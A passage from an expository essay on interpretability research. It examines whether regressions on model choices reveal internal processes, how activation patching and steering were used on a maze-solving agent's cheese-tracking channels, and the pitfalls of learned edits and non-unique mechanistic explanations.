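$$r = r_{\text{learning}}\times r_{\text{estimation}}$$

Neither factor can be greater than 1, so for GPT-4o both must be at least 0.84. Learning and estimation must therefore both have worked fairly well, but the product doesn't show which caused the remaining error.

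Some of the gap between the instilled and estimated weights must come from estimation error. Fifty choices between two options give limited information about five weights, and none about their overall scale, because doubling all five would leave every choice the same. A rough calculation, assuming independent and uniformly distributed attributes, suggests that even if a model had learned the weights perfectly, the estimated weights would correlate with the instilled ones at only about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between instilled and learned weights would be about 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini.

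Even with a correlation of 0.84, some estimated weights can also have the wrong sign. If both sets of weights were normally distributed, about 18% of the estimated weights would have the opposite sign from the instilled ones. Most of these would be close to zero, where a wrong sign matters least.

The experiment is good evidence that a regression can recover a network's weights when the network chooses roughly by a weighted sum. It gives much less support to the maze regression, because the maze distances are correlated and nobody trained the maze agent to use a weighted sum of them.

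### A process or a pattern of choice

Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights as part of the models' "internal processes". The regression alone doesn't justify that description, because different processes can produce the same choices. One network could calculate a total score for each option and choose the higher one. Another could calculate the difference between the options on each attribute, then weight the differences and add them up. The two methods always agree, because

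$$\sum_i w_i a_i-\sum_i w_i b_i=\sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)$$

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two options' values. A regression would give both networks the same weights, although only the first has an internal score for each option.

Hainmueller and colleagues consider it a strength of conjoint experiments that the results don't depend on how respondents decide. The average effects are valid whether people add up weighted attributes or go through the attributes in order of importance. For the same reason, the effects can't show which method people used. Hoffmann and colleagues' regression explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores, but they conclude only that the model behaves "as if" it applies a weighted sum.

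Plunkett and colleagues found further evidence by asking the models to report the weights in separate conversations, where they could not work them out by looking at their own choices. The reported weights correlated with those estimated from the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

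This makes it more plausible that the models store something that corresponds to the weights. But a report is also a behaviour, and a model could produce it without inspecting the process behind its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to give accurate reports.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point. They argue that for a model to introspect in a strong sense, its report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and it must have a representation that is about another of its own representations. They consider the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues well controlled on the first requirement, although an outsider who could collect enough of the model's choices could also estimate the weights. They consider it an open question whether the experiment meets the second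 requirement, because the model might just retrieve a stored fact about its preferences. Their objection is to the interpretation of the experiment, which they did not try to replicate, since their own experiments test other claims about introspection.

The follow-up by Atkinson and colleagues shows directly that similar choices can have different internal causes. They compared two stages in the training of Qwen3-32B. The weights estimated from the model's choices correlated with the instilled weights at 0.82 in the earlier stage and 0.92 in the later one. The accuracy of its reports differed far more. The weights it reported correlated with those estimated from its choices at 0.25 in the earlier stage and 0.83 in the later one.

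They then built 32 pairs of models, one from each stage, and trained both members of a pair on the same new character. Every model's choices matched the instilled weights with a correlation of at least 0.9. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In the accurate models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the others, the contribution to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choosing peaked eleven layers later.

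## Looking for the feature inside the network

Similar choices can have different internal causes, so to test whether the maze agent uses path distance internally, a researcher has to change the network's activations while it runs.

The main technique is activation replacement, also called activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the donor, and saves some of the network's activations. They then run it on a second input, the recipient, overwrite the same activations with the saved values, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the two inputs differ in only one feature, and the overwritten activations carry that feature to the later layers, the network should behave as if the recipient had the donor's value of the feature.

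### An experiment for path distance

Two of the mazes described earlier would make a good pair because the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the same in both, but the path is 7 steps long in one and 15 in the other. Suppose the agent's first move is towards the cheese with probability 0.9 in the 7-step maze and 0.3 in the 15-step maze, and the researcher has found a group of activations in one layer that changes with path distance. The next table shows the results to expect in the 7-step maze if that group carries only path distance and no other activations carry it.

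| Activations replaced in the 7-step maze | Donor | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 |
| The group | The 15-step maze | 0.3 |
| The group | A 7-step maze with different walls | 0.9 |
| A random group of the same size | The 15-step maze | About 0.9 |
| The whole layer | The 15-step maze | 0.3 |

The second replacement of the group controls for the walls, since lengthening the path always changes them. If this replacement also lowered the probability, the group would be carrying information about something other than path distance, such as the number of turns. Replacing the random group shows how much any replacement of that size disturbs the agent.

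Replacing the whole layer gives 0.3 whether or not the hypothesis is right, because the later layers of this network get all their input from that layer. The 0.3 is useful as a reference for the size of the effect. If replacing the group gave 0.6, the group would account for half of the difference between the mazes.

If replacing the group had no effect, the network might still use path distance, because other activations could hold a second copy of it that is enough to keep the agent's choice the same.

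Mini and colleagues published an experiment of this kind for the position of the cheese, but none for path distance or either of the other two distances in their main regression.

### The cheese-tracking channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that keeps the layout of the image, so an activation near the top right of the grid responds mainly to the top right of the maze.

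Peli Grietzer looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They found eleven such channels by eye and called them cheese-tracking channels.

Tracking the cheese is weak evidence that the network uses a channel. Even an untrained network of this kind would probably have some channels that track the cheese, because its filters keep the layout of the image and some would happen to respond to yellow. The team therefore replaced the activations of all eleven channels with activations from other mazes.

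Some donor mazes had the cheese in the same place as the recipient maze, and others had it elsewhere. The walls differed in both cases. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, a donor with cheese in the same place should change nothing, and a donor with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

| Measure | Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere or anywhere |
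|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes in which the likeliest action at the decision square changed | 11 cheese-tracking | 11% | 40% |
| Average change in action probabilities | 11 cheese-tracking | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Average change in action probabilities | 11 random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row comes from 200 mazes, and the difference of 29 percentage points is about seven times its standard error. These channels clearly affect the agent's choice, and much of the effect depends on where the cheese was in the donor maze.

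It is harder to say whether 40% is a lot. Even moving the real cheese would not always change the most likely action, since the new position may lie in the same direction, or the agent may ignore the cheese in both places. A useful comparison would be the share of mazes in which moving the real cheese to the donor's position changes the most likely action, but the team did not report it.

The average changes in the other two rows come from 30 mazes. They look tiny partly because they cover every open square, and most of the 97 open squares in a 13×13 maze offer no real choice. If the probability of an action changed by 50 percentage points at the decision square and stayed the same everywhere else, the average change would be only about 0.5 points.

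This dilution doesn't explain why the average change was so large when the cheese was in the same place. If the eleven channels depended only on the cheese's position, the replacement would have copied in identical values and changed nothing. Instead, the change was 0.88%, which is 70% of the change with random donors and more than the change from replacing random channels. The team suggests that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on actions, which could explain why replacing these channels had more effect than replacing random ones. But the channels must still depend on something besides the cheese's position.

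The comparison between the columns supports a weaker claim, that the cheese's position matters much more in the cheese-tracking channels than in typical channels of the same layer. Letting the position vary added 0.38 points to the change for the cheese-tracking channels and nothing for the random channels.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The team also steered the agent by choosing a target square and manually setting the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations.

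Editing the activations worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated that edits to about eleven activations would succeed about half the time for targets in the top left of a large maze and 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and computed a score for the direct path to each square:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} p_i\right)^{1/t}$$

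Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of taking the correct action at step *i* of a path with *t* steps. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates. On a 20-step path, an agent that was certain to take the correct action at 19 steps, but had only a 0.07% chance of turning correctly at the one remaining junction, would also score about 0.695.

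Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The team concludes that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese besides these eleven channels. That is plausible, but the edits only crudely imitated cheese's effect on the channels, because they set one value per channel and left the rest unchanged. A better test would copy in the eleven channels' activations from the same maze with the cheese moved to the target. If the agent still responded less than it does to real cheese, other channels would have to carry some of the information.

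In another experiment, the team did use donors that differed only in the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it, which gave a "cheese vector" for the whole layer. Subtracting this vector at the starting square just restores the activations for the maze without cheese. But the team kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved through the maze, when the result was no longer guaranteed.

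In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In most of the examples examined, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, so the vector seems to represent the cheese's position and not a general desire for cheese.

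Adding the vector had no effect. Grietzer's explanation was that the network could already detect the cheese, so a stronger signal at the same place made no difference. An experimenter who tried only addition would have wrongly concluded that these activations didn't matter.

### Position is not distance

The regression therefore describes the agent with three distances, while the internal experiments describe it with a position carried by the eleven channels. The team located none of the three distances inside the network.

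If the channels depend only on the cheese's position, as the team hypothesised, they can't encode two of the distances. The path distance from the decision square to the cheese depends on the walls, and so does the location of the decision square. Such a channel has the same values in the 7-step and 15-step mazes, so it can't carry the difference between them. Yet the team's hand-made edits indicate that this difference changes the agent's choice. The network must therefore combine the cheese's position with information about the walls elsewhere, either in other channels or in later layers.

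The cheese's distance from the corner is a different case because it depends on both the cheese's position and the size of the maze. In the team's examples, the agent went to the donor's cheese position if it was near the top-right corner, but usually went to the top right instead if the donor's cheese was at the bottom right. The unmodified agent also ignores cheese more often when it is far from the corner, so at least part of this effect seems to pass through the cheese-tracking channels.

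However, later layers could produce the effect without computing a distance. A later layer might multiply each activation in a cheese-tracking channel by a weight and add up the results. If the channel is active only at the cheese's position, and always with the same strength, the sum depends only on the weight for that position. The cheese was always near the top right during training, so training could have made the weights larger there. The weights might vary with straight-line distance from the corner, with the number of rows plus columns from it, or in some irregular pattern.

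A regression would hardly distinguish the first two possibilities, because straight-line distance is almost perfectly correlated with rows plus columns. Turner made a similar point when a reader asked why the distance to the corner predicted so well. Turner was confident that the relationship was real, but did not strongly believe that the network used that exact formula.

Later work on the same network examined its last convolutional layer, which is the last layer with a grid layout. Several channels there are associated with a direction of movement. Channel 73, for example, tends to be active when the agent is about to go right. In 25×25 mazes, when the agent was at the decision square and channel 73 was strongly active, the agent went right 98% of the time, whether or not the maze resembled the training mazes. In these cases, the cheese was also to the right 98% of the time when it was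 in the top-right 5×5 region, but only 33% of the time when it was elsewhere.

A researcher who studied only mazes like those used in training might therefore conclude that channel 73 represents the direction of the cheese. In other mazes, the channel is a much better match for the direction the agent will take than for the direction of the cheese.

Channel 121 is similar but is associated with going up. Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised how often the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52% of runs. An increase is expected if the channel pushes the agent up, since the route to the bottom right seldom goes up. Zero is also a common value for this channel, so the edit was fairly natural.

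The known variables are a position in the middle of the network and a direction near its end. The network has to use the walls to compute the direction from the position, but it doesn't have to count steps. A signal that fades as it spreads through open squares, as in the earlier example of two networks with the same behaviour, would also make the agent sensitive to path distance.

### A motivation or a belief

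The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why they didn't call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change what the agent believes but not what it wants.

Turner replied that "motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, which tracks the cheese if there is any. On this view, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's position is one way to redirect its motivation. Grietzer's reason was that channels carrying the same information about position seem to start different computations, each of which favours the cheese under slightly different conditions.

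The steering results fit the reader's description somewhat better, because the agent sometimes ignored the edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This suggests that the channel supplies a location and later layers determine whether the agent goes there.

In this network, it is hard to tell whether a channel represents a location or a motivation, because training rewarded only going to the cheese. One could instead train an agent to approach cheese in green mazes and avoid it in blue ones. If editing a channel moved both the place the agent approached in green mazes and the place it avoided in blue ones, the channel would represent a location. If the edit attracted the agent in both kinds of maze, "motivation" would be the better description.

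### An agent with several goals

A follow-up project in 2026 looked for internal targets in an agent with more than one. The researcher trained a smaller network on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key to open locks and reach a gem.

In one experiment, the agent walked down the same corridor while the researcher swapped the object at the end. The same channels in the later convolutional layers were active for all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell together as the agent moved, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96. The activations distinguished the objects by their overall level, which someone looking for a "blue key channel" in those layers would have missed.

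The researcher then put the four objects in separate arms of a maze without locks, so that the agent could go straight to any of them. The next table gives the results of adding the same number to every activation in the last convolutional layer.

| Number added | Object most affected | Share of runs in which the agent took it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
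| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

The agent could still find its way around, so the edit redirected it without destroying its ability to navigate.

The researcher found an explanation for the green key by watching complete games. Strongly negative activations covered the areas that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. Adding a positive number makes the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent has the blue key and needs the green one. This doesn't explain why adding a negative number attracts the agent to the red key, and the researcher is unsure of the reason.

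In another experiment, the researcher set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, which is within their normal range. The agent went to the fourth arm in every test. When the researcher shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. These activations therefore mark places to visit, even though their average level differs from object to object.

The researcher is more cautious about the uniform shift. It reliably changes the target, but it may do so through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to select a target. Many single-channel edits in the same project also worked only at values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such edits show that the later layers can respond to activations that may never occur in ordinary games.

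### When an edit opens a new route

Even an edit that uses realistic values can work through an abnormal route. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, gave an example with three neurons. Let the first and third neurons copy the input, let the second always be zero, and let the output be

$$2h_2 + h_3$$

In normal use, the output equals the input and all the information passes through *h*₃. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant.

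| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with *h*₃ from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with *h*₁ + *h*₂ from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher replaces the sum of the first two neurons and leaves their difference alone. The sum has to be 5 and the difference 1, so *h*₁ becomes 3 and *h*₂ becomes 2. The output changes exactly as if the researcher had replaced *h*₃. But the edit works only because it gives a nonzero value to a neuron that is otherwise always zero, so it doesn't show that the network keeps the input's value in *h*₁ + *h*₂.

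Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. One is to repeat the edit without its disconnected part. Here that means replacing *h*₂ alone, which has no effect because *h*₂ is zero for both inputs. The other is to compare how much the two parts vary in ordinary use, since a part that hardly varies can't normally carry much information.

They also attributed a result in a real language model to a dormant route, but Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation. The example's arithmetic is correct, but it can be hard to establish that a route in a large network is dormant.

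The maze team's replacements are less prone to this problem, because the team copied whole channels of values from real mazes, and copying a channel that is always zero changes nothing. The combination of activations could still be abnormal, because the eleven channels held one cheese position while the rest of the network was processing an image with the cheese elsewhere.

Edits can also appear to have a larger effect than the network's own mechanism because researchers choose edits that have large effects. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, uses training to find the direction in the activations whose replacement has a desired effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine the puzzling result that replacing this direction alone often changes the output more than replacing all the activations at the same place.

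In one example, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads film reviews and predicts either "terrible" or "great". Replacing the model's final internal state before the output with the state from a review of the opposite sentiment changed the log-odds between the two words exactly as much as changing the whole review. Replacing just one learned direction in that state changed the log-odds 3.0 times as much.

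Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of replacing separate parts of a state (more precisely, parts at right angles to each other) add up to the effect of replacing all of it. If the whole has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about

$$1 - 3 = -2$$

The learned direction leaves out activations that would normally pull the output back, so it is not a purer version of the network's own mechanism.

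The usual training objective keeps improving as the desired word becomes more probable, so the method selects directions with exaggerated effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of changing the whole input instead, the directions' effects at the final state came close to that target in fourteen models. Inside the networks, training with the usual objective sometimes produced directions that had an effect even where replacing the whole state had no significant effect.

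They recommend always comparing a learned edit with replacing the whole state. This comparison would not expose the illusion in the three-neuron example, where the misleading edit and the full replacement both change the output by 4, so researchers also need the check for dormant routes.

Mini and colleagues did not train a method to find their channels, but they tuned the size of their edits to steer the agent as strongly as possible. The value of +5.5 therefore does not show how strongly the network normally marks the cheese. The replacements from real mazes are better evidence of what the network does in ordinary use.

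### More than one explanation can fit

Even if an activation experiment works, with realistic values and all the right controls, another description of the network might fit the results equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic explanations are unique, and their results indicate that researchers can match many different algorithms to the same network.

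The problem becomes extreme if researchers may translate between activations and variables in any way they like. Sutter and colleagues (2025), who proved the theorem mentioned earlier, also tested untrained networks with random parameters in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. With a flexible enough translation, the networks' outputs after replacements matched those of the hypothesised algorithm more than 80% of the time.

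In the maze example, a sufficiently powerful translation could take an image of a maze, compute that the path to the cheese is 7 steps long, change that number to 15, and produce an image of a maze with a 15-step path. The agent would then act as if the path were longer. Under the rules of the test, this would count as finding path distance in the pixels, even though the researcher had only edited the maze. The result is evidence that path distance influences the agent's behaviour, but not that the network uses path distance internally.

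One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums of activations. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of limit a dilemma, because a strict limit can miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form, while having no limit makes the test uninformative. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues noticed that even a weighted sum sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and suggested that the weighted sum might be partly learning the task itself. Geiger and colleagues' reply, described earlier, is to prefer descriptions that also predict what the network does with new inputs.

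Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control in either case. An untrained maze agent might well have channels that track the cheese, but setting one activation in such a channel should not send the mouse to the chosen square. The maze team avoided the problem of flexible translations by choosing whole channels by eye. This limited them to variables that a person can recognise in a 16×16 picture, and path distance may not be one of them.

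Partly because complete explanations are so hard to obtain, some leading teams have changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they can test directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes investigations of unwanted behaviour, which often depend on finding out which contextual factors drove a model's decisions. Researchers fit behavioural regressions to answer much the same question.

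Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata finds that ordinary architectural improvements make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in that layer made sense in the original model, which was one reason many had believed that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

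If this working hypothesis holds more widely, researchers could look for a feature such as path distance in single neurons and replace those neurons' values, without training a method to find a direction. They would still need to replace those values to show that the neurons affect the decision.
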